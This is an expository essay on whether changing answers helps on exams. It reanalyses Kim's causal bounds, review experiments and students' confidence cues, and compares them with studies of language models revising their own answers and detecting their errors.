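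## What counts of changed answers can prove

Students gain on average from the answers they change, and some models gain from a second pass, but this doesn't show that either would do better by changing more answers. Students choose which answers to change, and the ones they leave alone may be correct much more often. Before advising anyone to change more, we would need to know what would have happened if those answers had been changed too.

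In *Apples to Oranges*, Yongnam Kim works out how much of this we can learn from an answer sheet. Kim uses the potential outcomes framework, a standard way of defining cause and effect in statistics. Each answer has two possible marks, one if the examinee changes it and one if the examinee keeps it. The effect of changing is the first mark minus the second, which is +1 if changing gains the mark, −1 if changing loses it, and 0 if changing makes no difference.

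Researchers usually see only one of the two results. A doctor who gives a patient a drug can't also see how the same patient would have done without it. With exam answers, the missing result is often easy to work out from the answer key.

Kim averages the effect over three sets of answers:

- Changed answers: what examinees gained or lost by the changes they made.
- Kept answers: what they would have gained or lost by changing the answers they left alone.
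- All answers: what would have happened if they had changed every answer.

### True/false questions

A true/false question has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right, and changing a right answer always makes it wrong. If we know whether one answer is right, we also know whether the other is.

| What the examinee did | Symbol | Mark if kept | Mark if changed | Effect of changing |
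|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong answer | KW | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Changed wrong to right | WR | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Changed right to wrong | RW | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Kept a right answer | KR | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the symbols stand for the number of answers of each kind, the average effects are:

- Changed answers: (WR − RW) / (WR + RW)
- Kept answers: (KW − KR) / (KW + KR)
- All answers: (KW + WR − RW − KR) / (KW + WR + RW + KR)

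The last formula simplifies to 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of first answers that were right. KW and WR are the answers that were wrong at first, and RW and KR are the ones that were right, so the effect of changing them all is (1 − *p*) − *p*. A student with 80% right who changed every answer would end up with 20%.

Exam researchers have compared the number of wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes since the 1920s. The difference between these counts is the numerator of the first formula, so it correctly shows whether the changes people made helped or hurt on balance, without any adjustment for ability. Many of these researchers also concluded that changing answers is a good idea in general, which the formula doesn't support.

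### More than two options

When a question has three or more options, a student who gives up a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. This causes no difficulty for the answers that students did change, because the first and final answers are both on record. We only have to add the wrong-to-wrong changes, WW, which have an effect of zero. The average effect for changed answers becomes

(WR − RW) / (WR + RW + WW).

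Right answers that students kept are also easy to deal with, since changing them could only lose the mark. Wrong answers that they kept are harder, because if they had switched, some students would have found the right option and others would have picked another wrong one. Kim therefore calculates lower and upper limits for the average effect for kept answers. The lower limit, −KR / (KW + KR), assumes that none of those students would have found the right option, and the upper limit, (KW − KR) / (KW + KR), assumes that all of them would have.

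Kim applied the formulas to a statewide mathematics test that 69,806 fifth-graders took. It had 53 questions with four options each. Excluding a few blanks, the pupils answered the first question as follows.

| First answer | What happened | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | 60,086 |
| Right | Changed to wrong | 111 |
| Wrong | Changed to right | 740 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 120 |
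| Wrong | Kept | 8,728 |

Changing answers helped the 971 pupils who did it. They gained 740 marks and lost 111, an average effect of 629/971, or +0.65 marks per pupil. Changing would have badly hurt the other 68,814 pupils as a group. Its average effect on them would have been between −60,086/68,814, or −0.87, and (8,728 − 60,086)/68,814, or −0.75.

Most of the other questions gave similar results. Averaged over the whole test, the effect was +0.40 for changed answers and between −0.60 and −0.20 for kept ones. The effect for changed answers was positive on 50 of the 53 questions. For all answers together, the effect was between −0.57 and −0.18, close to the figure for kept answers because pupils changed only 1.2% to 7.8% of answers on each question.

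Kim thinks both groups probably had good reasons. Pupils who changed an answer may have noticed a mistake, and those who kept one may have been sure of it. The figures support the explanation for changed answers better than the one for kept answers. The upper limit on the effect of changing the kept answers assumes that every pupil with a wrong answer would have switched to the right one. It is still negative whenever more than half of the kept answers are right, even if pupils kept them out of superstition.

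### The third-graders again

Kim also reanalysed the third-grade test at the center of the 2011 dispute. In 56,587 cases, a pupil's first and final answers were both wrong. The published table doesn't show how many of these answers were kept and how many were changed from one wrong answer to another, and it doesn't list the questions individually.

Bounding the average effect for all answers doesn't require that split. The effect is between −0.52, if changing would have fixed none of the 56,587 wrong answers, and −0.18, if it would have fixed all of them.

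For the other two effects, Kim ran a simulation ten million times, each time dividing up the wrong answers at random and spreading the pupils' answers over 65 imaginary questions. The effect for changed answers ranged from +0.15 to +0.78, and the effect for kept answers from −1.00 to −0.26. A hand calculation that pools all the questions gives almost the same range for changed answers. Dividing the net gain of 10,089 marks by the 12,997 changes visible in the table gives 0.78, and dividing it by the sum of those changes and all 56,587 wrong answers gives 0.14.

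The ranges are wide because they include implausible cases. The effect would be −1.00 only if pupils had switched every one of those wrong answers to another wrong answer. If they made as many wrong-to-wrong changes as wrong-to-right ones, the pooled effect for changed answers would be about +0.41, close to the fifth-graders' average.

Kim suggests these results settle the dispute, since changing answers helped where pupils chose to do it and would have hurt where they didn't. That explains how a gain and a loss could both be real. But the loss reported in 2011 came from misaligned data, so it's hard to say it measured either effect.

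### Comparison with random switching

The advice to keep a first answer rests partly on the idea that a change is a guess. If a question has *k* options and the first answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average gain from a random switch is

(1 − *kp*) / (*k* − 1).

With four options, random switching therefore pays only when the first answer has less than a 25% chance of being right.

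On the fifth-graders' first question, 86% of first answers were right. If the pupils had chosen both the answers to change and the new options at random, they would have lost about 82 marks per 100 changes. They gained 65 instead, so they must have known something useful.

The test-takers knew something about which answers to change, since only 11% of the answers they changed had been right. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so even switching those answers at random would have gained about 18 marks per 100 changes. The other 47 marks came from choosing the new option better than chance. Some of these changes may only have corrected slips in marking the sheet.

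If students make more wrong-to-right than right-to-wrong changes, that is good evidence that their changes were informed, provided their first answers weren't unusually bad. On a trick question that only 10% of students get right at first, random changes would also turn more wrong answers right than right answers wrong. Researchers who report only the changes leave out the first-answer score needed to rule this out.

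None of this shows whether students should change more answers. The effect for changed answers covers the changes they felt confident enough to make, and the effect for kept answers includes many they had no reason to doubt. A student deciding whether to change answers slightly more often needs to know the effect for the answers they nearly changed.

Suppose a student changes ten answers and gains a net four marks. Changing the next ten most doubtful answers might have gained two more marks or lost two, and the record would be the same either way. Among the fifth-graders, 8,728 kept a wrong answer to the first question, but we can't tell how many doubted it or had another option in mind.

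Kruger, Wirtz and Miller's experiment with SAT and GRE questions gives better evidence than counts of changed answers alone, because participants also recorded the options they rejected. They did worse when they stuck with a first answer than when they switched, which suggests that they may have been too reluctant to switch, though the questions on which they stuck may have been harder.

Kim advises that "examinees should do whatever they believe to be true." This is sensible on an exam without a penalty for wrong answers, but how well it works depends on how accurate the examinee's beliefs are. A student who has learned to distrust every second thought would follow this advice and still keep too many wrong answers.

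### Changing an answer and being allowed to review it

Counts of changed answers don't measure the benefit of being allowed to return to a question, because a student may look at an answer again and keep it.

In the companion paper on reviewing, Kim applies the same framework to this question. For the answers that students reviewed, the average effect of reviewing is (WR − RW) divided by the number of answers reviewed. An answer sheet doesn't show how many answers students reviewed, so we can tell from the counts whether reviewing those answers helped, but not by how much.

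Kim applied this to 71,902 fourth-graders who took a 53-question mathematics test. Wrong-to-right changes outnumbered right-to-wrong ones on every question except question 38, where 595 pupils changed from wrong to right and 1,238 from right to wrong. The text of that question isn't available, so nobody can say what misled them.

Computer logs record how many questions examinees revisit, including those where they keep their answer. On the medical licensing exam, Ouyang and colleagues found an average gain of 0.19 marks from 16 revisited questions. That is about 1.2 marks for every 100 questions revisited, compared with about 14 for every 100 answers changed. Most revisits didn't change the answer, so the gain per changed answer greatly overstates the value of revisiting a question.

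We know less about the answers that students never reviewed. If students had reviewed them, they would have fixed some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones. When Kim made no assumption about which would be more common, the range for the average effect of reviewing included zero on every question. Kim therefore suggests assuming that students would have fixed more answers than they spoiled. Under that assumption, reviewing helps on average on every question where wrong-to-right changes outnumbered right-to-wrong ones, which was the case for all but question 38.

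Kim calls this assumption plausible for students doing their best, but notes that it can't be tested with the data. The assumption is less secure when students do well at first. Suppose, for simplicity, that none of the fifth-graders who kept their answers to the first question had looked at them again. If a second look had made 1% of the 60,086 right answers wrong, pupils would have had to fix about 7% of the 8,728 wrong ones to break even.

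We can't infer the effect of reviewing answers from the effect of changing them. Pearl shows the general reason in *Is Scientific Knowledge Useful for Policy Analysis?*, which is that knowing how well a treatment works doesn't generally tell us how well a policy meant to bring it about will work. For example, knowing how strongly smoking causes cancer doesn't tell us how many cases a cigarette tax would prevent, since that also depends on who smokes less because of the tax.

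Permission to review an exam is like the tax in that its effect depends on which answers students then change. If all the fifth-graders had changed their first answers to question 1, they would have lost more than 50,000 marks between them, but the changes they actually made gained them 629.

Pearl lists some exceptions, in which the treatment and the policy have the same effect. If smoking had no effect on cancer, a policy that worked only by reducing smoking would have no effect on cancer either. The effects also match when the policy delivers the treatment to everyone and has no side effects, as with a program that vaccinates a whole population. The exam equivalent would be an order to change every answer, which no exam board would issue.

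### Experiments on allowing review

Researchers can measure the effect of a review policy directly by letting only some examinees review their answers. Vispoel (1998), in *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computer-adaptive and Self-adaptive Vocabulary Tests*, did this with tests whose difficulty varied with the examinee. Vispoel (2000), in *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computerized Fixed-Item Vocabulary Tests*, repeated the comparison with a fixed set of questions. In the figures below, the last row compares the two groups, and the other rows describe only the examinees who could review.

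| | 1998, varying difficulty | 2000, fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 5.23% | 3.63% |
| Wrong-to-right changes for each right-to-wrong | 2.92 | 2.25 |
| Examinees who changed at least one answer | 66.5% | 45% |
| Examinees who improved for each who did worse | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Extra testing time with review | 41% | 35% |

The counts of changes look like those from ordinary exams, but examinees who could review did not get significantly better results than those who couldn't in either experiment. Vispoel and Hendrickson found the same pattern in *Limiting Answer Review and Change on Computerized Adaptive Vocabulary Tests*. Scores rose slightly after review, but results did not differ reliably between review rules.

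The gain may be too small to detect this way. In the 2000 experiment, changes could have raised the average score by at most about 1.4 percentage points. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that review doesn't help.

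People may also take more care with their first answers when they know they can't go back. The ban would then raise first-answer scores and hide some of the benefit of review. Kim worries that the results might not apply to ordinary exams, because people may behave differently when an experimenter forbids review. But an exam board that banned review would have to tell candidates, and their extra care would be part of the policy's effect. Comparing first and final answers within the group that can review doesn't measure that part.

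### A second pass on every answer

In the standard experiment on language models, every answer gets a second pass, which removes the main obstacle in Kim's analysis of reviewing. The first answers show the accuracy without review, so the change in accuracy between the first and final answers is the average effect of reviewing all the answers. The model also gets no notice of the second prompt, so the prospect of review can't lower the quality of its first answer.

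For yes/no questions, we can also calculate the effects of changing answers. Zhang gives the necessary counts for several models, three of which are in the table below. Two answered BoolQ's questions about short passages. The third, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, answered Corr2Cause, a set of yes/no questions about whether correlations support a causal claim. The table also includes the fifth-graders' first question for comparison.

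| | Fifth-graders | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 86.3% | 85.8% | 89.3% | 66.6% |
| Revision rate | 1.4% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% |
| Changed answers that had been right | 11% | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Effect of changing, changed answers | +0.65 | +0.41 | −0.13 | +0.72 |
| Effect of changing, kept answers | −0.87 to −0.75 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.53 |
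| Change in accuracy (points) | +0.9 | +1.7 | −1.1 | +11.2 |

Like the pupils, Olmo and DeepSeek gained from the answers they changed and would have lost by changing the rest. Llama's changes lowered its score, but they weren't random. It changed 35% of its wrong answers and only 5% of its right ones. With two options, changes raise the score only if fewer than half of the changed answers had been right, and 57% of Llama's had been. So making more bad changes than good ones doesn't prove that a model has no information about which of its answers are wrong.

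These figures are approximate for the models. If Zhang scored unreadable answers as wrong throughout, a model that only fixed the format of a right answer on its second attempt would appear to have corrected a mistake. Some of DeepSeek's large gain could come from this.

Unconditional revision also opens to change the answers that a student would have left alone, which can turn a gain into a loss even if the student's skill stays the same. Suppose a student has 80 of 100 answers right and goes back to 20 doubtful ones, half of which are wrong. The student fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, gaining three marks and losing one. If the student had to review all 100 answers, the same rates would lead to a gain of six marks and a loss of eight.

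Real students would probably do better than this on the extra 80 answers, because they would be less likely to change answers they were sure of. A model may do the same. A student or model that has to review an answer can still keep it, so the large losses Kim calculated for kept answers don't predict what a second pass will do.

Models differ greatly in how they use that freedom. Olmo-3-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, had 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems right both before and after review, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The system kept 1,301 first answers, 869 because the model explicitly kept them and 432 because of Zhang's rule for unclear responses. In that experiment, the second pass took extra computation and made little practical difference.

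At the other extreme, a second pass can come close to forcing a model to change its answer. Stav and colleagues suggest that a revision rate as high as Claude Haiku 4.5's in Codenames is a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. In Zhang's study, Devstral-2-123B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Reversing every answer would have reduced it to 8.6%. The model must have lost at least two-thirds of its right answers, though some of those losses may be due to unreadable responses.

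Researchers can also require models to change their answers, which no exam board would require of students. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models faced a question again and had to give a different answer from their first, without seeing the first. When they changed their answer, most models usually picked the option they had previously rated second. Experiments like this could fill the gap in Kim's formula for kept answers by showing how many wrong ones a forced change would correct. The results would be imperfect, because a model that can't tell what it answered before may repeat that answer by accident.

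*FoE* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that selection is the whole explanation. If it were, models might be expected to do better when they decide for themselves what to reconsider. The paper compares the first solution in a reasoning model's working with later ones. Later solutions corrected a wrong first one in at most 7.1% of cases, but led the model away from a right one in up to 18.8%. These are the highest rates across several models and sets of questions, not averages. Kang and colleagues found small average gains from similar unprompted checks.

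People can also gain when someone else makes them review their answers. Tao and colleagues tested crowdworkers who, like the models, could not choose which answers to review, and the crowdworkers still improved. They changed few answers, and mostly ones that were wrong.

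## Which answers examinees choose to revise

The crowdworkers, like students who gain marks by changing exam answers, must have had some way to tell which of their answers were wrong without an answer key. Psychologists usually explain this with the cue-utilization account, which Koriat set out in 1997. On this account, people can't look directly into their memories to see whether an answer is right, so they infer it from cues such as how quickly the answer came to mind, how familiar it feels, how hard the question seems, and whether they can recall a fact that supports it.

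A cue helps only as far as it predicts correctness, and some common cues predict it poorly. Serra explains in *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* that people think they know material better when it feels easy to process, even when that ease doesn't predict their test scores.

Hardy, Kostal and colleagues' *Beyond the Bubble* shows how much confidence and accuracy can differ. The researchers had 198 students explain their answers to questions about a geology textbook chapter, then sorted the explanations by type of reasoning. They did the same with explanations from 163 students in a 2025 study by Clark, Rivers and Overono, which used the same chapter. The table compares each type of explanation with an admitted guess.

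| Explanation | Extra confidence (points on a 1–5 scale) | Odds of being right, relative to a guess | Same odds in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a concept from the text | 1.52 | 2.81 | 1.94 |
| "It sounded right" or similar | 1.15 | 1.52 | 1.02 |
| Drew on outside knowledge | 1.11 | 1.63 | 0.67 |
| Compared or eliminated options | 1.07 | 1.64 | 0.95 |

Familiarity raised confidence about three-quarters as much as understanding did, but it was a much weaker sign of a right answer. In the 2025 study, answers that merely sounded right to students were correct no more often than guesses, and only answers backed by conceptual explanations were reliably better than guesses. A student who keeps every answer that feels familiar will therefore keep many wrong ones.

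### Guesses and known answers

Students' overall sense of whether they know an answer is more useful. In *The instinct fallacy* (2015), Couchman, Miller and colleagues had undergraduates label each first answer in a real psychology exam as a "guess" or "known" and note whether they revised it. Most of the revised answers were right. Couchman adds in The Conversation that when students kept their first answers to the questions they were least sure of, those answers were wrong more than half the time.

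Richmond reports in *The First Instinct Fallacy* that when students kept an answer they had marked as known, it was usually right. When they revised a guess, they were right significantly more often than when they kept one. Revising also worked better on guesses than on answers students had thought they knew.

In a second study, students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and they again did well when they kept the answers they were confident about. Couchman and colleagues conclude that both keeping and revising led to more right answers than wrong ones, and that students' confidence in each answer predicted whether keeping or revising it would work better.

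The advice drawn from these studies goes a little too far. Richmond suggests that teachers encourage students to change answers when their confidence is low, and The Learning Scientists tell students to tag their guesses and revise them all before handing in the exam. But students in the studies chose which guesses to revise, and they may have kept the ones for which they had no better option. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to reread a question, but it isn't enough to justify changing the answer.

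Students also have to record their confidence as they answer each question. Couchman argues that people forget how sure they felt once they move on to the next question, and students' judgments after the exam predicted their results poorly. After the exam in the first study, most students said that a first choice was more likely to be right than a revision, although the opposite was true on their own exams. Writing down confidence may therefore help students decide which answers to revisit. We can't tell whether it raised their marks, because every student in both studies did it.

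### Two experiments on confidence and revision

Hardy and colleagues measured more precisely how confidence affects the choice. In the smaller of their two experiments, 105 students read the geology chapter, answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer. After spending five minutes listing countries, they saw every question again with their first answer and could keep or change it. This design is unusually close to the standard experiment on language models because the researchers decided which questions the students would revisit.

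In the larger experiment, 298 students answered 16 questions in a single test, and a program recorded every option they selected before moving on.

| | 105 students, two passes | 298 students, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 46 of 840 (5.5%) | 833 of 4,768 (17.5%) |
| Students who changed at least one | 30.5% | 89.3% |
| Wrong-to-right, share of changes | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| Right-to-wrong, share of changes | 17.4% | 23.4% |
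| Wrong-to-wrong, share of changes | 32.6% | 21.1% |
| Average net gain, share of marks | 1.79% | 5.60% |
| Odds of changing, per extra point of confidence | 45% lower | 27% lower |

The two revision rates measure different things. A student who clicked on one option, read the rest and then chose another would count as changing an answer in the larger experiment but not in the smaller one. Castellano and colleagues counted this kind of change among trainee teachers and got a similar rate, 19%.

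The larger experiment's 5.6% net gain may also differ from the true gain over first answers, in either direction, because the researchers classified only the last change when students changed an answer more than once, as they did on 312 questions. For example, a student who went from the right option to a wrong one and back again counted as making a wrong-to-right change, although the first answer was already right.

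The smaller experiment also gives better evidence that confidence guides revision, because students rated their first answers before they could change them. In the larger one, the rating was on the same page as the question, so some students may have changed an answer and then rated the new one.

Even in the smaller experiment, students kept most of the answers they doubted. The reported odds imply that a student who changes 5.5% of answers at their usual level of confidence will change about 10% of answers one point below that level and 16% of those two points below.

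That may have been sensible. About 67% of first answers were right, and each extra point of confidence roughly doubled the odds of being right, so an answer two points below a student's usual confidence would have about a 34% chance of being right. Switching it at random on a four-option question would succeed only 22% of the time. Students needed a reason to prefer a particular alternative, beyond doubting their first answer.

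### Asking students to explain their answers

Having to write an explanation might give students that reason, since a student who can't defend an answer may notice what is wrong with it. In the 2025 study, students who had to justify their answers scored higher on an immediate test than students who didn't. About three-quarters of the students who had to justify their answers said that doing so led them to change answers at least some of the time.

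Hardy and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning about half of the students in each experiment to write justifications. They found no significant effect on accuracy, confidence or how well confidence tracked accuracy. In the larger experiment, students who wrote justifications got 66.7% right, compared with 65.2% for the others.

They were no more likely to change their answers either. The larger experiment is fairly informative, since its results are compatible with anything from 28% lower odds of changing an answer to 14% higher odds. The smaller one had only 46 changes, so it could have missed even a doubling of the odds. All the students in both experiments also had to rate their confidence, which may have made the comparison groups more reflective than ordinary examinees. But the results give little support to students' 2025 reports of how often explaining made them change their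 minds.

### Knowing an answer is wrong and acting on it

Students might change few answers because they can't tell which ones are wrong, or because they are reluctant to act on their doubts. Psychologists can separate the two explanations with signal detection theory, which was developed for problems such as detecting a faint signal in background noise. In this theory, doubt varies from answer to answer and is stronger, on average, for wrong answers. A student changes an answer when doubt about it passes some threshold. The gap between the student's doubts about right and wrong answers measures how well the student can tell them apart, and the height of the threshold measures the student's reluctance to change answers.

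In the smaller geology experiment, for example, the reported averages imply that about 562 first answers were right and 278 were wrong. Students changed 8 of the right ones (1.4%) and 38 of the wrong ones (14%). If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of answer, the two curves are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. The students could therefore tell their right answers from their wrong ones moderately well, but they changed an answer only when their doubt was very high.

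If the students had changed more answers, including 5% of their right ones, then with the same ability they would have changed about 29% of their wrong ones. In the experiment, about 60% of the changes to wrong answers were to the right option. If that had stayed the same, the students would have gained about 49 marks and lost 28, for a net gain of 21 instead of the actual 15. But if they had changed 20% of their right answers, they would have lost about 11 marks overall.

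These figures probably overstate the benefit of extra changes, because students would be less likely to find the right option when they had less reason to switch. They still show why students could be too cautious and yet right to keep most of their answers. A higher revision rate isn't evidence of better judgment, since a student can raise it just by switching for weaker reasons.

### Difficulty and confidence in the new answer

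Students also use difficulty as a cue. Best classified exam questions as hard or easy by how many students got them right. Procop and colleagues report that the top, middle and bottom thirds of the class all changed answers to hard questions more often than answers to easy ones. Hard questions are a sensible place to look for mistakes, but a student can't tell from a question's difficulty which of the other options is right.

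In *Answer changing in testing situations*, Stylianou-Georgiou and Papanastasiou (2017) studied the final exam of an educational psychology course. They found that monitoring could inform students' decisions when something drew their attention to the cues, and they called answer changing a "tricky" strategy. In *Exploring confidence accuracy and item difficulty in changing multiple-choice answers*, Fadillah, Ha and colleagues (2023) reported that unsuccessful changes were associated with harder questions and lower confidence. This may partly be because students changed more answers when a question was hard or they were unsure, which created more opportunities for unsuccessful changes.

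The effect of difficulty can also depend on confidence. Hardy and colleagues describe earlier research in which students changed answers regardless of how hard the question seemed if their confidence was low. If it was high, they mainly changed answers to questions that seemed difficult.

Fadillah and colleagues found no link between question difficulty and answer changes when 205 Indonesian students took the same 20-question reasoning test twice, three weeks apart. More answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But the students had to answer every question again after hearing that their scores were low, so they weren't choosing which answers to reopen. The test was also not very reliable, which would make a link harder to detect.

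A student who reconsiders a question has to judge the new answer as well as the old one. Procop and colleagues credit Skinner with first studying students' confidence in the change, in 1983. Changes that students were confident about went from wrong to right 74.6% of the time, compared with 57% for all changes in Waddell and Blankenship's meta-analysis, though the two figures come from different students and tests.

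Confidence in the new answer is probably a better guide to whether to switch than doubt about the first, because a student who seriously doubts the first answer may doubt every alternative just as much. Someone who has just remembered the relevant fact can be confident that the new option is better. Even so, about a quarter of the changes that Skinner's students felt confident about didn't gain a mark.

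### Marked questions and stated reasons

Many students mark questions they are unsure of so they can find them later. Like the confidence ratings in Couchman and colleagues' experiments, these marks save students from remembering their doubts. Procop and colleagues cite research in which high achievers marked questions more often than very low achievers.

In *Should they change their answers or not?*, Papanastasiou and Stylianou-Georgiou (2022) studied how 1,512 college students marked questions and changed answers. Students who were more aware of their own test-taking were more likely to mark questions, and those who marked questions were more likely to change answers. Students who said they changed answers more often had higher scores.

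Students who monitor themselves well may do better for other reasons, so this doesn't show that marking questions raises scores. The link between changing answers and high scores is also based on students' reports of what they usually did. When Papanastasiou counted actual changes on three exams, the correlation between the share of answers changed and the final score was almost zero (0.01 to 0.07). On two of those exams, stronger students made more wrong-to-right changes and weaker students made more wrong-to-wrong ones, so how well students chose their changes seems to have mattered more than how many they made.

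In interviews that Schwarz, McMorris and DeMers published in 1991, students also explained why they had changed answers. Forty-five percent said they had reread the question and understood it better, 31% said they had rethought it, and 20% said they had remembered more. If each student gave one main reason, only 4% gave any other, such as a slip of the pen, a clue from another question or a guess.

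Students may have given more flattering reasons afterwards, since "I thought about it again" sounds better than "I guessed". A student who talked themselves out of a right answer would also say they had rethought it. Rereading is probably the most trustworthy of the three reasons, because a student who missed the word "not" can point to the mistake. Correcting a misreading should also succeed more often than choosing again between two options the student could never tell apart.

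### Whether slow changes cause mistakes

Time is harder to interpret than any of the other cues. In Crabtree, Thompson and Robertson's *Answer Changing Behaviors and Performance* (2024), software recorded how long 158 first-year medical students spent on each question of an anatomy exam. Procop and colleagues give the average times when students changed an answer no more than once:

| What the student did | Average time |
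|---|---|
| Changed wrong to right | 45 seconds |
| Kept the first answer | 51 seconds |
| Changed wrong to wrong | 2 minutes 2 seconds |
| Changed right to wrong | 2 minutes 3 seconds |

Long deliberation may lead students to talk themselves out of right answers. Alternatively, not knowing the answer may cause both the delay and the bad change.

The times favor the second explanation. Students spent just as long on wrong-to-wrong changes, where they had no right answer to talk themselves out of. Crabtree and colleagues also found that students in the top quarters of the class took longer to choose their first answers and spent more time on the whole exam than those in the bottom two quarters. If taking longer led to wrong answers, these top students should have done worse.

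*Beyond the Bubble* comes closest to testing this directly, because the researchers randomly chose which students would have to spend longer. In the larger experiment, students who wrote justifications averaged 47.8 seconds per question and the others 16.4, yet the slower group scored no worse. The extra time included typing, so it wasn't equivalent to half a minute spent deciding between two options, but the result still counts against the idea that spending longer on a question is harmful in itself.

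In *Is that your final answer?*, Ferguson, Kreiter and colleagues (2002) also found that 190 medical and physician's assistant students spent more time on questions where they changed answers and changed more answers on hard questions. Their scores still rose slightly overall. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty and examinee ability on the medical licensing exam and found that the times for good and bad changes differed by only a couple of seconds.

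Taking a long time is therefore more likely a sign of doubt than a cause of mistakes, which limits its use in deciding whether to change an answer. A student who has struggled for two minutes has good reason to doubt both the new answer and the old one. To know whether slow changes are worth making, we would need to know what share of them gained or lost marks, which average times don't show.

Crabtree and colleagues warn that changing an answer was more likely to have a negative outcome. This seems to contradict nearly a century of research, but it may depend on what they counted as negative. If they included every change that ended on a wrong answer, even those that started on a wrong one, their finding matches the licensing exam, where more than half of changes ended on a wrong answer and scores still rose.

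Their warning is easier to accept for repeated changes to the same answer, which the weakest students made most often. When students changed an answer more than once, good and bad changes no longer differed in how long they took, so a quick change was no longer a sign of a good one.

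## Whether models can tell which answers are wrong

Students choose which answers to revise using cues such as confidence and difficulty. A language model could use the log-probability of its answer as a cue, but this number comes from the same calculation that produced the answer. If the calculation went wrong, the log-probability may be misleading too. To identify its mistakes more reliably, a model would need more information about the answer after writing it.

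### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists distinguish two ways confidence could arise. In a first-order system, a single signal selects the answer and also sets the confidence in it. Suppose a model gives Paris a 60% probability, Lyon 30% and Nice 10%. It answers Paris, and if it consults the same numbers again, Paris still comes first. In a second-order system, a partly separate process assesses the finished answer and can signal that it is wrong. People seem to do this when they can't recall a name but recognize that their guess is wrong.

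Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, argue that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors. This is slightly too strong, because a model whose best answer has only a 30% probability could infer that the answer is probably wrong, though it would have no better one to offer. A more useful test is whether the model's judgment of its answer contains information that the answer's log-probability lacks.

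They ran this test on Gemma 3 27B, a freely downloadable Google model, using 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Gemma first gave a short answer without any reasoning and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale. In a new prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only Y or N. Finally, they showed it that verdict as well and asked what it believed the correct answer was. Gemma always chose its most probable next word, so random variation between answers couldn't explain an improvement.

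Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. Some of that gain may have little to do with checking. The first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers were often long and included some reasoning, so the comparison isn't fair by Kamoi and colleagues' standard. GPT-4o graded both sets of answers, and its grades matched those from a simple text match on 93% of first answers but only 84% of second ones.

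### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. About 85% of the few answers it rejected were wrong. In signal detection terms, its separation between right and wrong answers was 1.67 standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 for the students in the smaller geology experiment. This comparison is rough because the student figure comes from answer changes instead of verdicts, and the questions were different. Like the students, Gemma had a very high threshold for rejecting an answer.

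Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, and tested Gemma on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The MNLI figures cover only the 3,395 cases where Gemma first answered "neutral", because it rarely changed its other answers. The harm and recovery rates below are approximate, derived from the other published figures.

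| | Gemma, TriviaQA | Qwen, TriviaQA | Gemma, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 75.5 → 79.2 | 58.5 → 63.2 | 59.4 → 66.1 |
| Right answers endorsed | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| Wrong answers endorsed | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| Harm rate | 1% | 2% | 18% |
| Recovery rate | 18% | 14% | 43% |

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well a signal predicts Gemma's verdicts. AUROC is the probability that the signal scores a randomly chosen endorsed answer higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

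On the trivia questions, stated confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for log-probability. Among wrong answers alone, the AUROC was about 0.7 for stated confidence and close to 0.5 for log-probability. Log-probability therefore couldn't explain which mistakes Gemma noticed, which supports the second-order account.

However, predicting Gemma's opinion of an answer is different from predicting whether the answer is right. Log-probability predicted correctness about as well as stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74. Any extra information in Gemma's stated confidence did not make it better by itself at identifying the right answers.

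Gemma's verdicts on its answers largely determined which ones it changed. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged incorrect and 27% of those it had judged correct. In both groups, only about a third of the changes led to the right answer. Among the 856 wrong answers it changed, neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. A statistical model combining these signals with log-probability scored 0.475, slightly worse than guessing.

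### A signal just after the answer

The researchers then looked for better information inside the model. As Gemma processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or symbol at each of its 62 layers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to make predictions from the activations at the line break right after the answer. Gemma processes text in order, so these activations reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to verify them.

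The probe predicted Gemma's verdict almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986, so the verdict was largely determined before Gemma reached the request for one. The probe also weakly predicted which changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the outward signals. Given one mistake that Gemma went on to fix and one that it replaced with another mistake, the probe would tell them apart about 61% of the time, so it is informative but a weak basis for a decision.

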